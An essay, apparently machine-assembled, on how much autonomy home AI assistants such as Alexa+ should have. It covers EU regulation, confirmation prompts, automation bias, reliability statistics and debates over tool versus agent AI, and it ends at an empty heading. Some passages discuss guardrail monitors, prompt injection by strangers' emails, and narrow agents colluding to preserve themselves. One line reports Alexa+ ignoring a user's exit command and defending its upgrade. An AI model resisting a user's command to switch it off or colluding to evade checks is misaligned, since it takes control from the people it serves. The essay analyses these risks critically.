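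The first duties began on 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. These duties also cover products already on sale.

The main requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to sell products with secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access and no known flaws that attackers could exploit. They must also provide security updates for the product's expected lifetime, normally at least five years. The law classes general-purpose home assistants as "important" products, along with smart locks, security cameras and alarms. Manufacturers may assess these products themselves only if they follow recognised European standards, and otherwise need an outside assessment. The largest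 fines are €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A speaker sold before December 2027 is exempt from the main requirements unless its maker substantially changes it, so many homes will have older devices for years. It is also unclear how regulators will apply the ban on known exploitable flaws to prompt injection, which Google expects to keep managing rather than eliminate. The standards could reasonably require strict limits on what an assistant may do after reading text written by a stranger. The law will do less to protect someone from a partner who owns the account, since even a perfectly secure speaker would still carry out the partner's commands.

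## How much should an assistant do without asking?

An assistant can act without asking when its mistakes are minor, obvious and easy to undo, such as turning on the wrong lamp. It should ask before buying something the customer can't return. Alexa+ now acts across this whole range, from starting a timer on command to completing a purchase while the customer is asleep. Asking gives only limited protection, though, because people who must approve many actions soon approve nearly all of them.

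### Five levels of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a scale for software agents, with five levels named after the user's role. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to work without its user's involvement.

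| Level | User's role | What the agent does | Similar Alexa feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Acts on command; may suggest things but waits for a yes | A timer |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work; the user can take over at any time | Filling a shopping cart together |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work but asks about preferences | Booking a haircut |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone and asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential | A cart filled on a schedule for review |
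| 5 | Observer | Decides everything; the user can watch or switch it off | Automatic purchases at a set price |

Feng and colleagues did not rate Alexa, so the last column is only a rough match.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" illustrates its five levels with a request for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy. The agent has the same model and tools at every level. At level 1, it suggests search terms while the user does the research. At level 4, it does the research itself and stops mainly for passwords and a final decision on the format. At level 5, it simply delivers the report. The developer chooses the level, so even a very capable model can be required to ask before every step.

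Autonomy also differs from what Feng and colleagues call agency, which depends on an agent's tools. A program that can use only a calculator has little agency, even if it runs all day with nobody watching.

Alexa's Hunches feature shows why both matter. When Amazon introduced it in 2018, Alexa might respond to "good night" by saying that the living room light was still on and offering to turn it off. Since 2021, owners have been able to let Alexa act on these guesses without asking. That moves the feature from level 1 almost to level 5, though the owner can still turn the light back on. The risk stays low as long as Alexa can control only the lights.

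Feng and colleagues think level 4 suits work with many low-stakes decisions, while level 1 suits expert work where errors have serious consequences. They doubt that level 5 is worth its risks in most cases. Their exceptions are tasks where a person's involvement makes the result worse, and closed test environments where the agent can't affect anything outside. They also propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. Because a new tool can change how an agent behaves, the developer would have to renew the certificate after adding one. Alexa+ would need renewals often, since Amazon keeps connecting it to more companies.

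### Approving a rule instead of a purchase

Amazon introduced Alexa for Shopping in the United States in May 2026. *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (Axios, 2026) described several ways it can act for a customer. A Scheduled Action can put pet food in the cart every month, and the customer then reviews the cart and pays. Auto-Buy completes the purchase itself once a product reaches a target price. According to Amazon, Buy for Me handles the whole order for some products from other shops, using the customer's main address and credit card.

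Auto-Buy requires approval only once, in advance. Modern Retail's *Amazon’s shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you* tested it in Rufus, the shopping chatbot that Alexa for Shopping replaced. Shoppers had to tick a box when they set the price, and then had 24 hours to cancel an order before it shipped.

The customer therefore approves a rule, and the rule has to cover circumstances that she would have noticed at the checkout. One of Amazon's examples of a Scheduled Action adds sunscreen to the cart if the price falls to $10 and the customer hasn't bought any in the last two months. Without the second condition, she could get another bottle a week after the last one.

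A user who is asked to approve a purchase also can't compare it with a better product that the assistant never mentioned. Techlicious points out that Alexa for Shopping includes sponsored products in its recommendations, and Amazon earns money when people buy. Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026) told other businesses that Alexa+ would bring up their brands when customers needed them. An assistant could carry out every instruction correctly and still lead people to spend more than they otherwise would.

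More is at stake when an assistant books travel. The travel company eDreams ODIGEO will let Alexa+ users plan and book flights, hotels, trains and hire cars through a service due within weeks, according to *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday* (Wilmot, 2026). Amazon is also working on a wallet that pays other companies with a customer's saved payment method. According to Digital Trends, the wallet was still a preview in July 2026, and Priceline and Virgin Atlantic were among the first companies testing a new way to connect their services.

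### What Alexa+ has to ask about

Amazon requires confirmation for most bookings. Amazon's *How to Book Local Services with Alexa+* explains that the assistant finds a hairdresser, asks about times and other details, and books only after the customer confirms them. Rides work the same way, and *How to Book Rides with Alexa+* adds that the ride company charges the default card in the customer's account with that company. If there is a cancellation fee, Alexa+ has to tell the customer and get her agreement. For tickets, it checks the date, venue and seats.

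Customers can require a spoken code for Amazon purchases made through Alexa, and can also restrict orders to recognised voices. Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa* notes that the voice restriction doesn't cover digital purchases such as Kindle books and films. A parent who has turned it on may wrongly assume that a child can't buy a film.

A fixed rule, such as confirming every ride with the user, is safer than leaving the model to judge which actions matter enough to confirm. Feng and colleagues list that judgement among the unsolved problems of level 4. Amazon's help pages describe what Alexa+ is supposed to do, but only tests could show how often it skips a confirmation or reads back the wrong details.

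### Did anyone agree to Alexa+?

Amazon upgraded many Prime members to Alexa+ without asking first. In late December 2025, it began emailing members that the move "won't require any action from you" (PiunikaWeb, 2025). By mid-January, many had found a new voice coming from their speakers. Complaints on Reddit were mainly about permission, more than price or performance (Ticong, 2026, *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning*). One user who had refused the upgrade for weeks woke up to find it installed, according to *Amazon Prime members are being auto-upgraded to Alexa+* (Thubron).

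Virgilio's *Cos'è Alexa Plus e perché è stato attivato ai clienti Prime* reported Amazon's reply that it had told members about the upgrade beforehand on the Echo, in the app and by email, and that they could go back at any time. The upgrade was free for Prime members. It also didn't give Alexa+ access to all their accounts, because customers still have to link services such as ride companies themselves.

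These are reasonable points, but giving notice is different from getting consent. A customer who doesn't answer an email may be content or may never have opened it. Switching back was also less dependable than it sounded, because it relied on the new assistant recognizing the command "Alexa, exit Alexa+". Some users reported on Reddit that it ignored the command or replied by defending the upgrade. A button in the app would have avoided that problem.

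Reddit complaints can't show how many members minded being switched to Alexa+. Amazon could have found out by having the old Alexa ask each household once, which would have taken a few seconds. In its product description, Amazon (2026) tells Prime members that they can start by saying "Alexa, upgrade to Alexa+", but it had already switched some of them.

### Ten steps at 99%

Booking a flight could easily take ten steps. The assistant has to understand the request, find the dates, choose the airports, search, compare fares, pick a flight, enter the passenger's name, add luggage, pay, and put the trip in the calendar. If each step is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, they multiply as they do in a voice command:

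0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

If a booking takes ten steps and an assistant gets each step right 99% of the time, about one booking in ten will have a mistake somewhere. To get the whole booking right 99% of the time, the assistant would have to get each step right 99.9% of the time.

Most of these mistakes happen before the assistant pays. By then it has completed eight steps, and the chance that at least one went wrong is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%. The best time to ask a single question is therefore just before payment, when it covers nearly everything that can go wrong and the customer can still refuse without being charged.

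### When is a question worth the interruption?

A question is worth asking if the harm it prevents, on average, is greater than the nuisance of answering it. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, d the share of wrong actions that the question catches, H the average harm of a wrong action if nobody asks, and a the cost of the interruption. The assistant should ask when

p × d × H > a

The harm H depends on whether the user notices the mistake in time to reverse it. If r is the chance that she does, k what the reversal costs her, and L the loss if the mistake stands, then

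H = (1 − r) × L + r × k

The invented figures below show how much the need to ask depends on the task. In this example, 3% of the assistant's actions are wrong, and asking the user first catches 80% of those mistakes. Answering takes the user ten seconds, which costs 5 cents if their time is worth $18 an hour.

| | Wrong light | Wrong groceries | Wrong non-refundable flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if the mistake stands (L) | $0.50 | $20 | $400 |
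| Chance of noticing and reversing it (r) | 95% | 70% | 20% |
| Cost of reversing it (k) | $0.05 | $3 | $25 |
| Average harm per mistake (H) | $0.07 | $8.10 | $325 |
| Value of asking (p × d × H) | 0.2 cents | 19 cents | $7.80 |
| Error rate above which asking pays | 86% | 0.8% | 0.02% |

Asking about the light causes far more trouble than it prevents. Asking about the groceries is worthwhile unless the assistant gets more than 99% of orders right. Asking about the flight is worthwhile even if only one booking in 5,000 is wrong, so no realistic improvement in accuracy would make the question unnecessary.

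The type of device is a poor guide to H. Switching off a smart plug is harmless if it powers a lamp, but if it powers a freezer, the owner may not notice until the food has spoiled. Shops can lower H by making orders cheaper to reverse. An older Business Insider report, *There's a hidden perk when you use Amazon's Alexa to order items*, described Amazon's free returns on physical goods ordered through Alexa and presented this as a tacit admission that ordering by voice didn't always work.

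The 80% is the most doubtful figure in the calculation, because it assumes that people pay attention to the question.

### Do people catch the mistakes?

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command on a user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

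Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command to see how they would respond. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic used the results to justify replacing most of these requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers also had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects. But even if real users were three times as alert, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

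When d is 13.6%, asking about the groceries saves only about 3 cents, so it is no longer worth an interruption that costs 5 cents. Asking about the flight still saves about $1.30, but most of the expected loss remains.

Asking more often doesn't help much either. In the ten-step task, about 9.6% of attempts contain a mistake. If people catch 13.6% of mistakes, asking once at the end reduces that to about 8.3%, and so does asking after each of the ten steps. Asking after each step could stop some mistakes earlier, but people would probably be less attentive by the tenth question.

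Users seem to think more about one question on a whole plan than about dozens on its parts. Anthropic found that they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of the requests about single commands, though some of those rejections were surely changes of mind or matters of taste.

Many people stop approving individual actions. In a study of agent autonomy that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reported. Among users with about 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%, according to jc-aiwiki, a set of unofficial notes on the study. The rate of interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users may have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong, which would be a sensible way to supervise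 a familiar tool. The figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments. Someone who asks Alexa+ to book a repair and leaves the room can't supervise it this way.

### Doctors with faulty advice

Expertise helps but doesn't solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI. Half of them received advice with errors planted in three of the cases. They scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors who received sound advice.

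Automation bias probably explains much of that gap. But the comparison group also had an AI assistant, and a good one, so part of the difference may come from help the other group didn't get. The trial was also small. Both effects appear in the title of another study of doctors and language models, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026).

Pathologists, who examine tissue samples, have done better in some tests. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), they judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample, first alone and then with advice from AI. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the AI's, and 38 of those changes were wrong. That is 7% of all assessments, but it understates how often bad advice misleads, because the advice was correct in many of the 560. Time pressure did not make these mistakes more frequent,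 though it seemed to make them larger.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports more reassuring results. The software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and a pathologist did worse by adopting its error in only 12 of those 120. But the pathologists could examine the tissue and form their own opinion, while a customer who hears "your flight is booked for the ninth" can't check the date without opening her calendar.

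*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military that attributed overreliance on automation to how people divide their limited attention. Checking a system that is nearly always right takes effort and seldom reveals an error, so people check less. As an assistant becomes more reliable, people may therefore check it less closely, including on the rare occasions when it is wrong.

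### Checking by ear

Spoken confirmations are harder to check than written ones. A reader can look at a flight's date twice and skip the rest, but a listener hears every detail once, in a fixed order. At a normal 150 words a minute, a 60-word summary with the airports, times, name, luggage and refund terms takes 24 seconds. Few people will listen closely to all of it while cooking, and "six fifteen" sounds a lot like "six fifty". Bickmore's experiments with health questions suggested that hearing a request repeated accurately can also make people trust whatever the assistant says next.

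Alexa+ shows ticket details on devices with a screen, according to Amazon's *About Ticketing with Alexa+*. Buyers also get an email, but only after the booking. An email at that point may be too late for a non-refundable fare, though it leaves time to fix a grocery order. For expensive purchases, Amazon could show the details on the customer's phone and wait for a tap before paying.

Researchers have tested several ways to make people check more carefully, mostly with doctors:

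- Explanations have disappointed. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which biased advice made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the software's reasoning did not remove the effect.
- Training was not enough for the doctors in Pakistan, although without an untrained group it is impossible to tell how much it helped.
- A 2026 trial that *AI Consilium* also reviews had some doctors use AI for a first opinion and others for a second. Both did better than doctors with conventional resources, but the collaboration did not reliably beat the AI alone.
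- Feedback worked at the clinics in Nairobi, where clinicians resolved more red alerts after coaching and comparisons with their colleagues.

The Nairobi remedy would be hard to copy at home, because no household has a manager to review its Alexa approvals. A simpler approach is for the assistant to ask rarely, so that its questions still stand out, and to put the detail most likely to be wrong first. "This ticket can't be refunded. Leave on Friday the ninth?" takes about five seconds and is much harder to approve by reflex than a full itinerary.

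A delay can protect people who approved something without thinking. Customers have 24 hours to reconsider an Auto-Buy order before it ships, with the actual order and price in front of them. Airlines and ticket sellers would have to agree to a similar delay, and fares can rise during it.

### Who pays when the assistant gets it wrong?

Amazon's *How Third-Party Services Work with Alexa+* says that customers with a question or problem after booking with another company through Alexa+ have to contact that company directly. This makes sense if, for example, a hairdresser cancels. It is less helpful if Alexa+ chose the wrong day, because the hairdresser received a valid booking and did nothing wrong. A refund then depends on the seller's terms, Amazon's goodwill, and whether the customer confirmed the wrong day when Alexa+ read it out.

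Confirmation gives the customer a chance to catch an error, but it also gives the company legal evidence that she agreed to it. If people approve most of what they hear, companies could use confirmations to make customers pay for their software's mistakes without preventing many of them.

European law will soon make it easier to claim compensation for some kinds of harm. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law that left it unclear whether software counted as a product. The new directive covers software, including AI, and online services that a device needs to work. It could therefore cover both an Echo and the servers that interpret its commands.

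A person who claims under the directive has to show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. Courts can order a company to hand over relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, when the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. The maker also remains responsible for defects caused by its later updates, which matters for a speaker whose software can change overnight.

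The directive covers death, injury, recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of private data. If a defective assistant switches on a heater and burns down the kitchen, the family may have a claim. But the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a non-refundable ticket to the wrong city. The EU's usual 14-day right to return things bought online doesn't cover flights either. The traveller would have to rely on her contract with Amazon or the airline, and on national law.

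She would also have to show what she asked for. The recording and transcript in her Alexa history would be the best evidence that she said Austin and the software transcribed it as Boston. If she had followed the usual privacy advice and set Alexa not to save recordings, she might have only the transcript, which would show Boston.

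## Can a bounded assistant safely be given more to do, one step at a time?

A bounded assistant can safely take on more if software outside its language model limits the damage each new power can do, and if its developers gather fresh evidence before raising the limit. A good record at one task is weak evidence about the next, as Watson's move from quiz questions to cancer treatment showed. This approach also works only if companies are willing to stop, though competition gives them reasons to continue.

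### The argument and its premises

The case for gradual extension rests on four claims:

1. An assistant with a bounded task can fail in only so many ways, and testers can find them.
2. As people use the assistant, its developers get a record of how often it fails.
3. Each step adds one new power, together with a check on that power.
4. If a step goes badly, the developers can reverse it.

If all four are true, nobody has to decide now how much an assistant should eventually do. A company could let its assistant fill shopping carts for a year, study the mistakes, and then let it pay for small orders. Any serious problem would appear while the assistant could still do only a little harm.

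Hospitals extend a junior doctor's duties in much the same way. But the doctor remains the same person, whereas an assistant may run on a different model after an overnight update.

### Tool AI, AI services and Scientist AI

Several researchers have proposed versions of this argument for AI far more capable than Alexa. They disagree about what should stay bounded.

The simplest proposal is for an AI to display its results and let a person decide whether to act on them. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made it in 2012 while criticising the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the passage. One of his examples was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, but leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. Karnofsky called such software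 a tool. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the result. Programmers can nearly always separate calculating from acting, so he expected that even an AI with very general abilities could run as a tool. Watson was another example, because it could list its top answers with a score for each.

Karnofsky also described how a tool might gain some independence. At first, a tool that needed more data could only propose ways to collect it. Programmers could later drop particular steps of human review, one field at a time, once those steps had clearly worked as intended.

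Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, put the limits on each product instead. He proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a defined job. In his main example, a translation system might draw on a great deal of knowledge about history, chemistry and psychology, but only to translate text. Developers would build and improve these services separately from running them, so they could test a stable product thoroughly before releasing it. Some services could be agents, and some would help develop new services.

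Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, wants the most capable system to have no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system that would explain observations and estimate how likely statements are to be true. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the means to act, and goals. Scientist AI would have no goals and could do little except give probabilities. It could also act as a guardrail for other systems by estimating the harm from an agent's proposed action and blocking the action if the risk is too high.

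| Proposal | What limits the system | Who acts | How its role could grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | It shows options and does not carry them out | The user | Programmers drop review steps that have proved reliable |
| AI services | Each product has a defined task | People, or products built for the task | Developers add more services |
| Scientist AI | It estimates probabilities and has no goals | People, or agents that it can block | It checks more kinds of action |

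Alexa+ is already more than a pure tool, because it makes bookings and purchases. It looks more like one of Drexler's services, or like the narrow agents that Bengio and colleagues think people might operate safely. They suggest limiting what such an agent knows, what it may do and how far ahead it can plan, and adding a guardrail as well.

A follow-up paper explains how the guardrail would decide. In Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the software compares the chance of harm if the system acts, p₁, with the chance if it does nothing, p₀. It blocks the action when

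ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)] > α

where α is a threshold that people set. If harm has a 0.1% chance without the action and a 1% chance with it, the odds of harm rise about tenfold and the left side is about 2.3. A threshold of 0.7, which allows the odds to double, would block it.

The calculation is easy, but it needs accurate estimates of harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that their training method would seldom produce a dangerous predictor, provided that several assumptions hold. Their proof doesn't cover deliberate misuse or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They list what the software that prepares the training data must do, but they don't supply a finished program, and nobody can yet install this guardrail in a smart speaker.

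### Can testers find the failures?

Testers can find most of the failures when an assistant has few possible actions. Suppose it may buy only 20 products, in quantities of up to five, for delivery to one of two addresses. A program could try all 200 possible single-product orders in minutes, but no tester could do this for everything Amazon sells.

Even with 20 products, people can phrase their requests in endless ways, so nobody can list every misunderstanding in advance. The limit is still useful because testers can work out the worst possible order without knowing what might cause it. If the most expensive product costs $12, no misunderstanding can produce a single-product order over $60.

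The claim that failures can be found is therefore strongest for an assistant with a restricted list of actions, and weak for a language model with a web browser. Each new ability also brings failures that couldn't have been seen in the old task. For example, a year of choosing shopping carts well doesn't show whether the assistant will pay for one of them twice.

### What does a clean record prove?

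An assistant that fails on average once in 1,000 orders has a 37% chance of placing 1,000 orders without a mistake, so a clean record can make it look more reliable than it is.

More generally, if the assistant fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

Statisticians usually ask how high the failure rate p could be before a run of n trials with no failures would have less than a 5% chance. The chance of such a run is about e^(−pn), and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so the answer is p ≈ 3/n. This is the approximate upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate.

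Drug safety specialists call this the rule of three. They use it when a feared side effect has not appeared in any trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. It works equally well for assistants:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
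| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |

Showing that an assistant fails less than once in 10,000 tries takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A household that gives 18 commands a day would need four and a half years to reach that number. Amazon, with hundreds of millions of devices, could collect that many commands to control lights almost at once, but collecting 30,000 bookings of an unusual kind would take much longer.

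Testing alone can't show that a system meets a very low failure rate. Bengio and colleagues note that aviation keeps the chance of catastrophic failure below one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Aircraft engineers therefore also rely on backup systems and on understanding how each part fails. Nobody understands a language model's failures nearly as well, which is a good reason not to give it tasks that need such a low failure rate.

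The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that "no serious adverse effects were seen" means little unless researchers looked for them thoroughly. If customers report only one wrong order in five, a company with no complaints after n orders can conclude only that the failure rate is below 15/n. It then needs 150,000 orders without a complaint to support a claim that would need only 30,000 if customers reported every wrong order.

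Repeated trials can also make a record look stronger than it is. If 600 households each reorder the same cat food 50 times, the company has 30,000 clean orders. But if the assistant always handles a household's cat food correctly once it has done so the first time, the record amounts to only 600 separate tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.5% instead of 0.01%. Salako and Zhao (2022) studied this problem for nuclear plants and self-driving cars in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, and found cases in which a perfect record justified less confidence than a record with some failures. One plausible reason is that a very long clean run may suggest that the tests kept repeating an easy case.

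An assistant can also have a low average failure rate and still serve one group badly. If 300 of 30,000 error-free orders came from people with dementia, then by the rule of three we can only say that their failure rate is probably below 1%, compared with 0.01% for all users. Companies that use an average to justify removing a check may remove it for the people who need it most.

### When does the count start again?

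The count should start again when the task or the model changes. For self-driving cars, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test mileage as evidence of reliability only if it comes from the same version of the software. Engineers can model how reliability has improved over many versions, but an update can make it worse, so each version still needs some road testing.

This rule is hard to apply to language-model assistants because their makers change them often. Suppose an assistant books 5,000 flights a month and its maker replaces the model every month. Even if every booking is right, no version will make enough bookings to establish a failure rate below 3/5,000, or about one in 1,700. Replaying old requests through the new model is much quicker, but it can't show how customers will respond to the new model's questions.

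Throwing away all the old evidence may be too strict when a change is small. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes statistical methods that let earlier driving count as evidence about a new version. These methods depend on assumptions, for example that the change did not make the car less safe. An assistant's developers could easily defend that assumption after fixing a typo in one message, but they would first need evidence for it if they had switched to a new language model.

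The same paper describes staged release, in which a clean record at each stage decides how much further a car may go. A simple version uses the rule of three. After n clean trials, if the failure rate is no higher than 3/n, the next m trials should produce on average no more than

m × 3/n

failures. When the next stage is as large as everything before it, m equals n and the limit is three failures. A company that jumps from 3,000 orders to 30 million accepts the possibility of 30,000 failures. Small steps therefore have a real advantage, provided that the company waits long enough between them for mistakes to come to light.

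### Can harmless steps add up to a large change?

Small increases can greatly expand what an assistant is allowed to do, especially if people compare each one only with the one before. If a company raises a $30 spending limit by 25% every three months, each increase looks modest, but after three years the limit is about $437. Setting a ceiling at the start prevents this, since anyone who wants to exceed it has to justify the whole change.

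New powers can also be dangerous in combination, because an assistant that gains them one at a time can still use them all together. An assistant might first learn to read email and later to pay with a saved card. Each power may pass its own test, yet together they could let a stranger's email cause a payment. An assistant with 5 powers has 10 possible pairs to test, and one with 20 has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

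Drexler's services raise this problem on a larger scale. Each has a narrow job, but he intends them to provide general intelligence together. He thinks this is safer than one all-purpose agent because developers can inspect the parts separately and no single goal has to guide the whole. He also argues that people can easily prevent collusion between advisory systems. But he accepts that his model "brings ample risks", including more power for people with bad intentions.

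Bengio and colleagues are more worried about collusion. If narrow agents try to preserve themselves and have complementary skills, they might achieve together what none could alone. Home assistants show no sign of this. Their more immediate weakness is that a booking passes through several companies' software and each company tests mainly its own part, so somebody has to test the complete transaction, including the refund.

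Adding a check with each new power doesn't necessarily keep an assistant safe, because automation bias makes each extra question to the same customer less useful. Using another AI as the check helps if it makes different mistakes. Suppose an assistant proposes a wrong payment once in 100 orders. A check that misses one error in ten lets through one wrong payment in 1,000 orders. If the check tends to make the same mistakes as the assistant and misses half the errors, it lets through one in 200. Bengio and colleagues want a guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it supervises. *AI Safety* (2026) proposes supporting such a guardrail with other controls that are at least partly independent of it. For payments, the most useful independent control may be a simple program that rejects anything over $30.

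### Can a company really reverse a step?

A company can usually withdraw a power from an assistant, but it can't always undo what the assistant did with it. For example, the company can turn off automatic payments in minutes and refund a wrong grocery order, but it can't reverse a mistake once a stranger has read an email or a traveller has missed a flight.

Taking a task back from an assistant becomes harder as people come to depend on it. A customer may forget what she normally buys, and a company may dismiss the staff who used to review orders. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the American essayist Gwern Branwen gives the example of drivers who follow satellite navigation and lose the skill they would need to correct it. If nobody can do the old job well, taking it back may be more dangerous than leaving it with the assistant.

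The commercial cost of switching back also grows, and a company may remove the option entirely, as Google did with Google Assistant on phones. A reversible step therefore needs a working alternative, staff or customers who still know how to use it, and regular practice at switching back. Otherwise the company's plan to do so might fail when it is needed.

### When people can't judge the suggestion

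Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, doubted that Karnofsky's tools would be nearly as safe as they sounded. In his 2012 reply he argued that someone still has to write the program that chooses the suggestions and explains them, however reassuring "it only makes suggestions" sounds in English. The program needs a model of the world and of what the user wants to choose suggestions, and a model of what the user will understand to explain them. A mistake in any of these models could produce a harmful plan that a person then carries out.

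Human approval gives little protection if the person can't evaluate the plan. Yudkowsky imagined a system that recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that will supposedly cure cancer. A person reading the sequence can't tell whether the protein would work, and the system's full reasoning may be far too long to follow.

Karnofsky had already answered an earlier version of this criticism, which held that an AI needs goals even to decide how to think. He replied that ordinary software searches through many options without having goals, and that the critics hadn't shown why more capable software would be different. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a commenter on Yudkowsky's side makes much the same case against tool AI but does not "completely deny" that a tool might be safer than an agent.

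Yudkowsky's objection has little force against an assistant that suggests milk and bread, since the customer can read the list, but it becomes much stronger as the advice gets harder to check. This gives designers a practical stopping point, because user approval should count as a safeguard only when the user could recognise a bad suggestion. Users often couldn't do so if an assistant recommended combining two medicines.

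### Why do tools tend to become agents?

Even if tools are safer than agents, people may turn them into agents. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen argues that agents will outcompete tools because customers want results. For example, someone who asks for directions usually wants to get somewhere, and would be happier if the car drove itself there.

He uses Amdahl's law, a rule about speeding up a process with several parts, to explain the pressure to remove people. As software gets faster, the person accounts for a growing share of the delay. If a person's review takes half the total time, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed. Suppose an assistant fills a shopping cart in 5 seconds and the customer checks it in 55. Making the software instantaneous would cut the total only from 60 seconds to 55, while removing the check would cut it to 5.

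Branwen also thinks agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to collect and which experiments to try can learn more efficiently. He adds that an agent can always decline to act, so in principle it can do at least as well as a tool. This argument is about performance, and it assumes that the agent has learned when not to act. People worry that an assistant will make mistakes about when not to act.

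Computer administrators have long experience of moving programs from answering questions to acting. One of them, commenting on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, described first writing a program that answers a question and then, once it did so reliably, letting it act with as little human input as possible. This stepwise approach evidently works well enough for him to continue, but he learned to do it safely only after many errors, and he still gets surprises.

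Drexler expects people to keep the most important decisions. He accepts that competition can favour handing fast, routine choices to AI systems, but argues that quality matters more than speed in strategy, and that a system able to make an excellent decision could also suggest it to a person. He adds that senior people will probably want to keep their authority. This argument is persuasive for a company's five-year plan but less so for household shopping, which most people would gladly delegate.

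Karnofsky's answer was that anyone who releases an untested agent to get ahead of rivals is ignoring ordinary good practice, so the remedy is to stop them. That is fair, but it turns a technical argument into a political one. A tool offers no protection against somebody who wants an agent. Bengio and colleagues admit that a user could turn even Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers.

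### Where should the steps end, and how fast will people take them?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue that risks to people rise as users give up more control. They object especially to systems that can write and run their own code without human limits, but accept that less autonomous agents can be useful. Their position supports extending an assistant's role gradually up to a point, but not removing every limit, however good its record.

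One objection is that keeping a person in charge isn't always safer, because people make mistakes and are too slow for some tasks. But a system can act quickly within limits people have set, as an automatic circuit breaker does. Mitchell and colleagues' argument is strongest against letting the system change those limits itself.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more optimistic about the pace. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a capability and putting it to use. Organisations have to change their habits, rules and training before they can use a new technology widely, and they move especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. If this continues, society will have time to learn from small failures.

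Their argument fits hospitals better than smart speakers. A hospital has to buy an assistant, connect it to the hospital's records and train staff to use it. Amazon moved many Prime households to Alexa+ with an update they hadn't requested. Customers may take months to trust it with their shopping, but the feature can reach millions of homes overnight. Gradual adoption in the home therefore depends largely on whether the company chooses to release features gradually.

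### Did AI companies stop when they should have in 2026?

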